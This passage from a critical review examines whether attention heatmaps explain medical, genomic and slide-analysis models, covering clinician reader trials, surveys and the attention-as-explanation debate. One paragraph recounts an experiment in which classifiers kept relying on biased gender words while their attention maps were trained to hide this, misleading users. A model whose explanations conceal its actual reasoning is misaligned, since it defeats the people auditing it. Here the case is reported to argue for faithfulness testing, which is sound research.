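Such a review can rule out little, because the neuropathologists could make sense of the highlighted regions whether the model's prediction was right or wrong. Gemistocytes, a type of swollen tumour cell, are a known sign of an IDH mutation. The neuropathologists found them in high-attention regions of tumours that the model correctly classified as mutated, where they seem to explain the prediction. They also found them there in mutated tumours that the model classified as not mutated, where they contradicted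 the prediction. When the model wrongly predicted a mutation, the highlighted regions contained artefacts and inflammatory cells, and the team suggested that ambiguous features had caused the error.

The paper also argues that the model uses cues that people can't see. As evidence, it reports that the model detected the mutation in 62% of tumours whose appearance pointed to the other diagnosis. If this is right, an expert looking at the highlighted regions would miss those cues and attribute the prediction to whatever features were visible there.

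Expert reviews don't always favour the maps. In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology* (2026), one pathologist compared five models' heatmaps on the same four slides. Some maps were focused and others diffuse, and the models did not capture all the relevant structures. Four slides is a very small sample, but the paper only makes claims about where the heatmaps focus, which a pathologist can judge.

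### Do heatmaps help people predict the model?

A good explanation should help people know when a model will be right. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people from their university's psychology subject pool, none of whom had a background in computer vision. The model was a network that identifies birds in photographs. Akula and Zhu randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. One group saw only the network's predictions, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation.

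The participants then judged whether the network would classify images correctly. If $C$ is the set of images it gets right and $W$ the set it gets wrong, the measures are

$$\text{JPT} = \frac{\text{images in } C \text{ expected to be right}}{|C|}, \qquad \text{JNT} = \frac{\text{images in } W \text{ expected to be wrong}}{|W|} ,$$

where JPT stands for justified positive trust and JNT for justified negative trust. Reliance is proportional to their sum. Participants who trusted every prediction would have perfect positive trust and no negative trust, so the test rewards telling good predictions from bad ones.

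In the five groups that saw heatmaps, trust and reliance did not differ significantly from those in the group without explanations. Two other types of explanation did better. One showed how important a concept, such as stripes, was for the prediction, and the other showed how the image would have to change to get a different prediction. Participants rated the usefulness of these two at 7.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps.

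The paper's title is broader than what the experiment tested. The five heatmap methods were Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). Akula and Zhu applied them to a convolutional network with no attention layer, so no participant saw an attention weight. With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. One limit of the format may still carry over to attention heatmaps. Like Grad-CAM, they show a place but not what mattered about it, so a wing could be highlighted for its colour, shape or pattern.

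Other papers use "attention" just as loosely. *Deep learning-based breast cancer detection with customized ensemble attention* (2026) calls the Grad-CAM maps in its reader study "attention maps". Real attention maps are rare in such studies. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and only two used attention maps. Most of what researchers know about how clinicians respond to heatmaps therefore comes from other kinds of map.

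### The heatmap or the diagnosis?

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave pathologists attention heatmaps in *A Weakly Supervised Deep Learning Model and Human–Machine Fusion for Accurate Grading*. Their model grades kidney tumours on the Fuhrman scale, which depends on the size and shape of the cell nuclei. A trainee and a senior specialist each graded 445 slides five times without the model, then five more times with its heatmap and grade. The model alone had an accuracy of 0.771.

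| Pathologist | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 0.737 | 0.787 |
| Specialist | 0.824 | 0.856 |

This design can't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the grade, because the pathologists always saw both. If the trainee had ignored every heatmap and copied the model's grade, accuracy would have risen to 0.771, which is not significantly different from the 0.787 the trainee actually reached (p = 0.90). The specialist did better than the model, so copying can't explain that result, but the grade alone could have served as a second opinion. Practice may also have contributed, because the aided readings came last, after both pathologists had already graded every slide five times.

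Zheng and colleagues also used the heatmaps to describe how the model works. In the highlighted tumour areas, nuclei were larger and more irregular at higher grades, and the team took this as a sign that the model follows the established grading criteria. But pathologists assign the grade based on these features, so random tumour patches from the same slides would probably have shown the same trend.

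Other studies have controlled for the order of readings. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (2020), 11 pathologists diagnosed the same 80 slides in two sessions at least two weeks apart, with the assistant's help on half of the slides in each session. Practice therefore affects aided and unaided readings about equally, but the comparison still tests the assistant as a whole rather than its heatmaps alone.

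To measure the effect of a heatmap, researchers have to compare readers who see only the model's prediction with readers who see both the prediction and the map. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and when the explanations led surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

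*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps, then assessed the same images with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Because the readings with maps always came second, familiarity with the images could account for some of both improvements.

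### When the model is wrong

People who ask for explanations often hope that a strange heatmap will help doctors notice a bad prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 457 US hospital clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations.

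Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped a little, but clinicians still did much worse than without AI. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have warned clinicians of the bias.

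These explanations were not attention maps, so the figures don't apply directly to attention maps. But readers can also miss a model's mistake when an attention map reveals it. More faithful attention maps would not solve this problem, because the reader would still have to work out what a coloured area means and decide to overrule the model.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes, is one likely reason readers fail to do so. Suppose a model predicts cancer and the heatmap colours one region red. The pathologist looks there for signs of cancer and finds some slightly irregular nuclei, but misses equally irregular nuclei in a blue region because they don't look for them. The pathologist concludes that the model used the same features a pathologist would have used, and becomes more confident in both the prediction and the map. The same thing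 can happen to biologists who look up the genes or sequence positions that a model highlights, since they can find some reason for almost any of them in a large literature.

A sensible-looking highlight should only slightly raise a reader's confidence that the prediction is correct. In the doctors' review of ProtoPatient, 55% of the model's predictions were correct overall, compared with 61% of those whose highlights the doctors considered mostly relevant.

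A related problem is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice too readily. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that it got wrong. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. Those heatmaps were drawn by hand, so poor faithfulness can't explain the result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

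Still, the location of a heatmap can help warn doctors that a prediction may be wrong. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that four algorithms for classifying colon polyps were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. Radiologists got a similar warning from the chest-tube maps in Wollek and colleagues' study. Perhaps doctors need a specific rule, such as distrusting a prediction when the map misses the polyp. An experiment could test this by comparing doctors who receive such a rule with doctors who see only the map.

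### Directing the eye

Defenders of attention maps can argue that a map is useful if it leads a pathologist to a small tumour in a large slide, regardless of which parts of the slide the model used. The finding that attention maps on slides mostly fail deletion tests does not refute this argument.

Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, accept that attention may not fully represent a model's behaviour but consider it a source of plausible reasons. Their model reads hospital notes, predicts whether a patient will die in intensive care, and gives each sentence an attention weight. A physician read the highest-weighted sentences one at a time and, after each, either predicted the outcome or asked for the next. The physician read about four sentences per patient on average and predicted the outcome correctly for 82.7% of patients.

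This is a better test than asking whether the highlights make sense, because the physician had to use them without knowing the model's prediction. But Feng and colleagues included only patients whose outcome the model had predicted correctly, and report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences. The physician recognised 96.3% of the survivors but only 69.2% of the patients who died, and commented that the meaning of a poor condition can depend on the patient's other conditions. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest showing the whole document with the important sentences highlighted.

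A trial of this use would measure how many tumours readers find, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer* (2022) reports all three for 16 pathologists and 110 slides. The pathologists detected 90.6% of cancers with AI assistance and 82.8% without it, and their average time per slide fell from 26.4 to 22.7 seconds. They correctly recognised about the same share of benign slides (78.2% with assistance and 79.9% without).

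Averages like these can hide a danger. Suppose pathologists find 80% of tumours unaided. With a map, they find 90% of the tumours it highlights but only 50% of those it misses, because they spend less time on the blue areas. If the map highlights nine tumours in ten, the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86 .$$

The map appears to help, but a patient whose tumour it misses is much worse off than without it. This could happen with very small metastases, since some slide models assign them little attention. The trial should therefore report results separately for tumours inside and outside the highlighted areas.

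A trial of attention heatmaps would also need the right comparison groups. Some readers should see no map, some the model's map without its prediction, and some a sham map that highlights tissue at random. If the sham map worked as well as the real one, the benefit would come from looking more carefully, not from the attention weights. Eye-tracking could show whether the map changes where people look. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) used webcams to track the gaze of 50 dermatologists while they diagnosed skin lesions, first with AI support and then with explanations added. The same technique could record how long pathologists spend on the areas that a heatmap leaves blue.

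## How have surveys and peer reviewers judged such claims?

Researchers who explain models of clinical text rarely check their explanations. In *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that only three of 42 papers included a dedicated evaluation of the explanations. They present attention as the leading interpretable method but also doubt that its weights explain a model's output.

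### How often do researchers evaluate their explanations?

Huang and colleagues searched four databases for papers published from 2018 to 2022 on language processing in healthcare and found 4,147 records. Restricting these to work on explanation left 234, or 146 without duplicates. They excluded 36 papers after reading the titles and abstracts and 68 more after reading the full text.

Eleven of the remaining 42 papers used attention as an explanation, more than used any other method. Three of the 42 evaluated their explanations, and two of those three used attention. Dong and colleagues judged their own model's highlights, while Teng and colleagues asked clinicians for their opinions. The third paper, on symptoms of depression, developed a numerical index, but its explanations came from a method based on sentence structure. By this count, none of the eleven attention papers measured the quality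 of its explanations numerically. The opinions of developers and clinicians can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

Only five of the 42 papers came with code, and 32 used private data, so outside researchers could seldom have run a deletion test on the original model.

The survey doesn't give a reliable rate for the whole field, because it missed relevant work. It doesn't cite the 2018 paper by Mullenbach and colleagues that introduced label-wise attention for diagnosis codes, the 2019 experiments on hospital notes by Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, or the 2022 paper on ProtoPatient. All three fall within the survey's period and subject, and at least the last two tested attention. Its search did not cover the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research.

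### Does being part of the network make attention interpretable?

Huang and colleagues distinguish interpretable models, which developers design so that people can follow them, from explainable ones, which need a separate method to explain them afterwards. One of their main findings is that researchers prefer interpretable methods, with 29 uses against 15 for explainable ones. This finding depends largely on their decision to class attention as interpretable. If they had classed its eleven uses as explainable, the count would be 18 interpretable to 26 explainable.

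The classification is questionable for many of these models. For example, Chen and colleagues added a layer of label-wise attention to BERT, a large pretrained transformer, to choose diagnosis codes. As in ProtoPatient, the transformer mixes information from across the note before passing it to the added layer, so the whole model is no easier to follow than BERT.

The survey's discussion acknowledges some of these problems. It warns that heatmaps show what a model "looks at" but not necessarily how it interprets that information, and that attention weights "do not linearly correlate with model outcomes". It also mentions the debate in language processing, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 reply but not the Jain and Wallace paper that prompted it.

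Jain and Wallace found that ranking words by attention often gave a different order from ranking them by influence. If more attention always meant more influence, a heatmap would rank the words correctly and pass their test, even if the relationship was curved. Someone who knew the dispute only from this survey, which describes the problem as a lack of linear correlation, might wrongly conclude that a different colour scale would solve it.

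Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe attention as a "major opportunity" for models that combine text, images and genetic data. They suggest that heatmaps over an X-ray and its report together can show which parts of each were most influential, and so overcome the limits of heatmaps over text alone. But this assumes that high attention means high influence, which their own warning gives reason to doubt, and adding a second untested heatmap does not make the first more faithful.

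### An earlier warning for medicine

Three years before, Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) had warned more precisely in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* that a network often computes attention over vectors that already combine several inputs. For medicine, they "would caution against the direct interpretation of attention" as a contribution to the prediction. They asked for more studies to separate an input's own contribution from that of its context.

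They applied this criticism to RETAIN, the 2016 network for patient histories. In their view, its attention weights show the importance of intermediate vectors rather than of the diagnoses or measurements themselves. They considered the problem worse in Attend and Diagnose, an attention-only model for clinical time series.

Even this survey is inconsistent, because its introduction lists RETAIN, along with LIME and SHAP, among the methods that preserve a model's performance "while producing good explanations". The later criticism deserves more weight because it includes a technical reason, but someone who read only the introduction would get the opposite advice. Huang and colleagues don't cite this survey.

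### No verdict from language processing

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the papers that took up the dispute between Jain and Wallace on one side and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other. They found that researchers in different areas often did not cite one another, and that this happened even within a single area. Studies also used different networks and usually drew their conclusions from one or two tasks of their own choosing. Bibal and colleagues did not say which side was right.

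One reason is that the answer seems to depend on the task. The review describes a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, which found that when a network labels a single text, attention acts much like a gate on each word and doesn't explain the model's reasoning. In tasks that involve two texts, such as translation, altering the learned weights made performance significantly worse, and the weights agreed better with other measures of importance.

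Most clinical applications are of the first kind: 35 of the 42 papers that Huang and colleagues surveyed classified text. But 14 of the papers used transformers, which are built from self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another. The comparison with a gate doesn't hold for self-attention, so the result counts most directly against heatmaps from the older recurrent networks.

Bibal and colleagues consider "effective attention" a promising way to make the maps more faithful. Brunner and colleagues had shown in 2020 that part of a transformer's attention may have no effect on the output. If $A$ contains the attention weights of one head and $V$ the value vectors, the weights can be split into

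$$A = A_{\text{eff}} + A_0, \qquad A_0 V = 0 .$$

The second part, $A_0$, adds nothing to the weighted average, so only the first part, the effective attention, affects the result. In the example with the input values 2, 2 and 0, the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) have the same effective attention, (0.4, 0.4, 0). The two heatmaps no longer conflict, and the third input correctly gets no weight.

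The difference could be large on a tissue slide. If a slide has 10,000 patches and each patch's vector has 1,024 entries, infinitely many weightings of the patches produce the same average. But effective attention corrects only one layer. It doesn't undo the mixing in earlier layers. It also doesn't show how later layers use the average, so it can't be used to distinguish evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

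### Training attention to look right

The other approach Bibal and colleagues recommend is supervised attention. People mark the words they consider important, and training penalises the network when its attention differs from these marks. Several studies found that this also improved the model's performance. Bibal and colleagues argue that users need explanations to be plausible as well as faithful, and that supervised attention can help with plausibility.

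A map trained to look right may no longer show when the model is wrong, as happened in a 2020 experiment that the review also describes. Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a gender bias, so that the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns. They also penalised the classifiers for attending to those words. The classifiers kept using the words, but the attention maps no longer highlighted them, and users wrongly believed that the classifiers were unbiased.

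Supervised attention is meant to help, but it changes the attention weights through a penalty during training, as Pruthi and colleagues did when they set out to deceive. Suppose a model predicts death partly from the name of the hospital ward. Training its attention to match a doctor's highlights could move the heatmap's colour to "respiratory failure" without stopping the model from using the ward. A deletion test is therefore more important when attention is supervised.

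### What counts as evidence of faithfulness?

According to Bibal and colleagues, researchers still don't know how best to measure faithfulness. Many studies treat gradients or LIME as the ground truth for evaluating attention, although these methods can also be misleading. Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods on transformers and recurrent networks and found only slight agreement among them. They concluded that an explanation shouldn't be judged by whether it agrees with other methods.

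This weakens another suggestion by Huang and colleagues, who propose checking interpretable methods such as attention and explainable methods such as SHAP against each other. A disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and both may omit the same thing even when they agree. A deletion test at least compares each map with the model's own output, although deleting parts of the input creates inputs unfamiliar to the model.

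Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) take a stricter view, arguing that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. This objection is strong for maps from deep transformers but weaker for a standard slide model with a linear final layer, where each patch's class score supplies the information the weights lack.

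Nearly all the experiments in the review used text, and only one of the studies it lists included images. Galassi and colleagues (2020), whose survey the review discusses, warn that an answer found with images might not apply to text. The same caution applies to using the text results to accept or dismiss a heatmap of a slide or a protein.

### Reviews written for biologists

Biologists can find very different advice in different reviews. *Mapping Data to Deep Understanding*, a 2022 review of methods for analysing coronavirus genomes, recommends attention as a way to look inside a neural network. It states that "high attention at a position implies potential significance", because attention correlates with the weight the model puts on that position. But attention is that weight, so the argument is circular. It gives no reason to think that the position affected the prediction or matters to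 the virus.

Like Huang and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* gives a double verdict. It credits attention models with "intrinsic interpretability" on the grounds that they identify the sequence positions that contribute most to a prediction. It cites as support AMP-BERT, a model for antimicrobial peptides whose attention falls on known functional motifs. This is evidence of where the attention falls, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on those positions.

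The same review summarises the 2019 dispute as a "critical" caveat and usefully passes on ways to check the weights, such as measuring how much they vary when training starts from different random numbers. Passing that check isn't enough, however, as the nearly even weights in the diabetes study by Kim and colleagues showed.

*Regulating genome language models*, a policy paper, also includes attention plots among the ways to explain a model. It suggests that a model predicting a promoter, a stretch of DNA where a gene's transcription begins, might attend to a known promoter motif called the TATA box. But it warns that attention plots may not match the model's actual decision process or the underlying biology. A regulator would need separate evidence on each risk, for example by changing the TATA box in the input to test whether the model uses it, and in a living cell to test whether the promoter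 needs it.

*Transformer models in genomics* is more critical. It argues that the interpretability advantage of attention is "narrower than it appears", and it compares attention with three alternatives:

| Approach | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Cheap and intuitive | Don't establish causality and may not reflect importance |
| Gradient-based scores | More faithful than raw attention | Sensitive to the reference input and to correlated bases |
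| Changing each base and running the model again | Closest to the experimental idea of a variant's effect | Expensive for whole genomes |
| Analysing the network's internal features | Explanations in terms of learned concepts | Still at an early stage |

The third approach deserves its high ranking because it measures the model's response directly. It can mislead when bases are correlated, though, because redundant inputs look unimportant when they are changed one at a time. The claim about gradients is too general. On tissue slides, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found that integrated gradients were more faithful than attention, but two simpler gradient methods were not clearly better than attention.

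### A direct test on gene activity

The critical reviews for biologists base their case against attention mainly on experiments with text. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* reports a test on biological data. The study used a graph-based neural network to look for signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in gene activity from blood samples. It then compared the genes that received the most attention to those that other methods ranked highest, including methods that alter the input and measure the effect on the prediction.

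The rankings ran in opposite directions, with a correlation as low as −0.57, where −1 would be exactly the reverse order. This is a stronger disagreement than the weak agreement that so few samples might have produced. Genes with high attention tended to matter less to the prediction by the other measures. Several of these genes also correlated with markers of many unrelated types of blood cell. The study suggests that attention reflected a broad technical or structural difference between the samples rather than the evidence for ADHD.

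Redundancy among genes could also explain part of the result. If attention favoured genes that correlate with many others, altering those genes one at a time would make them look unimportant even if the model used the information they share with the others. Altering whole groups of correlated genes would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result is a good reason not to present the most-attended genes as the most important.

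### Reviews of medical images and health records

In medical imaging, a survey's choice of metrics can favour one kind of claim. *Interpretable Medical Imagery Diagnosis with Self-Attentive Transformers* compares explanation methods by whether their maps depend on the class and by four measures of how well they outline objects. Raw attention scores 67.87 for pixel accuracy, 80.24 for mean average precision and 29.44 for F1, each out of 100.

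These figures measure how well the maps locate objects, and pixel accuracy is hard to interpret even for that purpose. If objects cover 30% of the pixels, a blank map is 70% accurate. For a researcher who wants to know why a network predicted cancer, it matters more whether the map depends on the class.

Models of health records usually get even less scrutiny. Citing a 2024 review by Siebra and colleagues, Leygonie, Lobry and Wendling (2025) write in *Evaluating Transformers Learning by Representing Self-Attention Weights as a Graph* that researchers typically show attention weights for a few examples, often to illustrate what a model has learned well, without comparing them with an independent standard. Their examples include BEHRT and Med-BERT, two transformers that treat a patient's diagnoses like the words of a text. To make the weights easier to interpret, other researchers have changed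 the input, for instance by adding a formal map of medical concepts.

To replace selected examples with a systematic test, Leygonie and colleagues combined the attention weights from many patients into one network of diagnoses. They used a version of BEHRT trained on French hospital records to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. Medical experts drew a second network showing which of the same diagnoses they considered related. If $w_{\text{in}}$ is the share of attention on links that the experts also drew and $w_{\text{out}}$ the share on all other links, the score is

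$$E = w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{out}} .$$

The two shares add up to 1, so the score ranges from −1 to 1. It needs a baseline, because attention spread evenly over all links doesn't generally score 0. If the experts drew a quarter of the links, evenly spread attention would score 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. A model that scored −0.2 would then be giving the experts' links more attention than an even spread would, despite its negative score.

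This tests plausibility much better than a few chosen heatmaps do, but it doesn't test faithfulness. Leygonie and colleagues also included only patient histories for which the model had predicted correctly, so the test can't show what the model attended to when it was wrong.

### What one peer reviewer asked for

Peer reviewers can ask for evidence before a claim is published, but journals often keep their reports private. A report posted in January in *Open reviews* (2026) discusses a preprint in which Katlowitz and colleagues recorded single neurons in the human hippocampus, a brain region best known for its role in memory, while people listened to stories. The team reported that the response to a word reflects a weighted sum of the words before it, and that these weights correspond to a language model's attention weights.

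The reviewer was positive about the study but wanted stronger evidence that the results weren't due to autocorrelation, the tendency of things close in time to resemble each other. Neighbouring words in a story often concern the same subject, and neural activity that follows the story will also be similar from one moment to the next. A link between the response to a word and the words before it could therefore appear even if the brain didn't combine them as the study proposed.

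The reviewer suggested two remedies. The first was to estimate what chance would produce by shuffling whole blocks or shifting the recording in time, which would preserve more of the autocorrelation. Katlowitz and colleagues had shuffled single words, which destroys the autocorrelation and makes the real data look more impressive. The second remedy was to test the statistical model on continuous passages or on a story left out of the analysis, because randomly chosen test words have close neighbours in the training data.

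The reviewer also objected to some of the language, and advised scare quotes around "attention" when the word refers to the hippocampus. But in the report in *Open reviews*, the reviewer doesn't question whether attention weights explain the language model, and even says that the match with these weights makes the result more interesting.

The reviewer's question about whether attention weights explain the language model is relevant if Katlowitz and colleagues claim that the brain and the model combine context in the same way, because the model's value vectors and later layers also affect how it uses earlier words. It isn't relevant if they claim only that the brain's weights resemble the model's attention weights. Testing weights that simply decline with distance would help with either claim. If those matched the brain data equally well, the original match would reveal nothing specific to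 attention.

The posted report includes no reply from Katlowitz and colleagues, so it doesn't show what they changed. A single report can't show how often reviewers question attention maps, and this one doesn't concern a diagnosis or a molecule.

A reviewer who wants to question a medical heatmap could start with two checks that Jin and colleagues recommended in 2021 and that apply directly to attention. One is a form of deletion test, and the other is to calculate published measures of faithfulness for several explanation methods.

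They also warned that some methods give different explanations for the same prediction when run again. This matters for LIME, which relies on random samples. An attention map would normally pass such a check, because a trained network usually computes the same attention weights each time it receives the same input. For attention, reviewers should instead ask for the network to be retrained with different random seeds, as Yadav and Subbian did.

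## Why did the warnings not end the practice?

Attention maps take almost no effort to draw, and few people have asked for proof that they are faithful. These are the two best-supported of seven possible reasons why researchers kept using the maps after the warnings of 2019. Applied researchers may also have missed the warnings, treated them as a minor caveat, considered the dispute unsettled, or doubted that results from text applied to their own data. The seventh reason is that the maps are sometimes good at finding things. The evidence for all seven is indirect, because none of the studies discussed below involved asking researchers why they publish the maps.

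### Did applied researchers know?

Ignorance of the warnings can explain some early papers. *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* appeared in February 2019, the same month as the warning by Jain and Wallace, so its developers could hardly have taken it into account. A year later, *Hybrid Network with Attention Mechanism for Detection and Location of Myocardial Infarction*, which describes a network for finding heart attacks in electrocardiograms, still credited attention with "strong interpretability". That phrase alone doesn't show whether the network's developers had read the warning.

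Clinical researchers soon had warnings written for them. Jain and Wallace worked with Mohammadi to repeat their experiments on hospital notes in 2019, Kim and colleagues published their diabetes study in December 2020, and Jin and colleagues included a warning in their 2021 survey of healthcare models. Kim and colleagues thought that clinical researchers had not taken in the earlier warnings, and wrote that the few earlier studies of attention's limits were theoretical, "making it difficult for clinical researchers to understand and accept the results". If they meant the 2019 papers, the description is odd, because those papers consist mainly of experiments. But it suggests that experiments on film reviews can seem remote to clinical researchers.

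The abstract of their own article advises against relying on attention to judge the importance of variables in clinical settings. But even this article, which is also a tutorial, says that attention "quantifies the importance of input variables".

By 2026, it was hard to attribute the practice in slide research to ignorance of the warnings. Jung and colleagues wrote that year that attention as explanation has "well-known limitations". In the same year, Li and colleagues and Meseguer and colleagues published attention maps of slides without removing any patches to test them.

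One could measure how far the warning spread by counting citations of Jain and Wallace by field and year. One would need to divide each count by the number of papers in that field and year that print attention maps, since a growing field will cite almost everything more often. One would also have to read the citing papers, because a paper can cite the warning whether it tests its maps carefully or not at all.

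### Caveats about other problems

Some developers attached a caveat to their maps but still used them as explanations. *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network* acknowledges that the weights can't show "whether the influence of the feature is positive or negative". In the same discussion, it claims that attention can help experts "understand the prediction outcomes" and help decision makers tailor decisions to individual patients. The caveat undermines that claim, because decisions about a patient usually depend on the direction of a feature's influence.

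The 2019 intensive-care paper contains the same caveat about direction but proposes a more modest use, suggesting that heatmaps "may be an effective means of generating hypothesis for future investigation". That use is defensible if researchers then test the hypotheses.

A third example comes from kidney transplants. In *Predicting clinical endpoints and visual changes with quality-weighted tissue-based renal histological features*, Tam, Soares and colleagues (2024) warn that attention maps "could often be ambiguous", because a square patch may contain several structures and a red square doesn't show which of them received the attention. They solved this by outlining each structure first and giving it its own weight. This makes the map sharper but doesn't test whether the prediction depended on the red structures. Tam and colleagues nevertheless define the attention weight as a structure's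 "fractional contribution" to the final prediction.

These three caveats concern direction, readability and resolution, not faithfulness. Someone who reads one of them could reasonably believe that the developers had dealt with the limits of attention.

There is less evidence that researchers cite the 2019 dispute and then ignore it. Vig and colleagues cited both sides in their protein study and called their own analyses purely associative. The developers of the court-case model also cited both sides, and they checked how predictions changed when they removed the sentences that received the most attention. Two papers can't show what is typical, but both groups knew of the warning and took it seriously, which fits the ignorance explanation better than the idea that researchers knew of the problem and didn't care.

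### A dispute without a verdict

The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter gave anyone who wanted to keep using attention as an explanation a respectable source to cite. They conclude in the abstract that earlier work, by which they mean Jain and Wallace's paper, "does not disprove the usefulness of attention mechanisms for explainability". This doesn't establish that any particular heatmap is faithful, and they proposed four tests for deciding when attention can serve as an explanation. A researcher who relies on the reply ought to run at least the simplest test, which replaces the learned weights with equal ones.

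Later overviews have kept the question open:

| Overview | Judgement |
|---|---|
| *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) | Researchers must be "extremely careful" when drawing conclusions from attention |
| *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) | The debate is "unlikely to be resolved soon" |
| *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) | The debate "did not conclusively prove or disprove" that attention is interpretable |

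These judgements are fair but easy to misuse. If the general question has no answer, researchers have more reason to test their own maps, because they cannot rely on a general result to support them. But it is more convenient to infer that an open question permits either practice.

The overviews also contain sentences that encourage the practice. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls attention weights "a direct indication" of what a model finds most important, just before reporting that researchers disagree about this. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) is more cautious and says raw attention is not enough to explain predictions fully. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) says neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support.

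The overviews show that the literature describes the matter as unsettled, but not that this description persuaded anyone to keep using attention heatmaps who would otherwise have stopped. Showing that would require applied papers that cite the reply as their reason for skipping a test.

### Did the 2019 results apply to other fields?

Pathologists had reason to doubt that Jain and Wallace's result applied to their work. The study mainly used recurrent networks that process text, and in 2019 nobody could tell whether the result would hold for tissue or proteins.

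Researchers who worked with clinical text could not say that the original experiments had left out their field. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) lists ten datasets from those experiments, and three are medical: hospital notes about diabetes, hospital notes about anaemia, and tweets about drug side effects.

Whether the warning applies to other data depends less on the type of input than on whether the network mixes its inputs before it computes attention, which Jain and Wallace suspected was the cause of the problem. Standard slide models do not mix their inputs first, so their developers could expect the warning to apply less. Developers of vision transformers and single-cell transformers had more reason to worry than developers of the recurrent networks tested in 2019, even though those tests included no images or cells.

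Doubt about a warning is also not evidence that a heatmap is a good explanation. In the slide field, Hense and colleagues published their deletion tests in 2024, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues followed with a larger study in 2026. A slide researcher was right to call the question open in 2020, but anyone who still does has to explain why those results don't apply.

### The cheapest map to draw

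Tam and colleagues state a practical reason for using attention. Slide software usually saves the patch vectors to disk and trains the slide model on these files. It discards the gradients inside the encoder because they would take up an enormous amount of space. That leaves the attention values, which they call the "most straightforward parameters that could be directly visualised".

Saving only the vectors made slide models practical to train. Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020) introduced CLAM, a widely known slide model and software package, in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*. They report that replacing the pixels with vectors shrinks the data nearly 200-fold, so researchers can train on thousands of slides within hours on a consumer workstation.

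But the missing gradients only rule out maps finer than a patch. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues point out that a method can score whole patches without using the encoder, because it only has to explain the part of the model that combines them. If a slide has 10,000 patches, each stored as a vector of 1,024 entries, the gradient of the output with respect to these vectors has about 10 million entries, which fit into 41 megabytes at four bytes each.

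With a linear final layer, even that is unnecessary. A patch's contribution is its attention weight times its class score, $a_k s_k$, and computing the score takes only one dot product per patch. That is about 10 million multiplications for the slide, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The usual heatmap leaves out a factor that takes almost no computation to include. On slides, using attention alone mostly saves the researcher's time. Attention values are "readily available", as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues put it, while a researcher who uses any other method has to choose it, program it and defend the choice to reviewers.

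Computation is a more serious obstacle in other cases, such as SHAP on hospital records and the mutation-based method for protein contacts. The mutation-based method needs thousands of runs, compared with one for attention.

### What the software does by default

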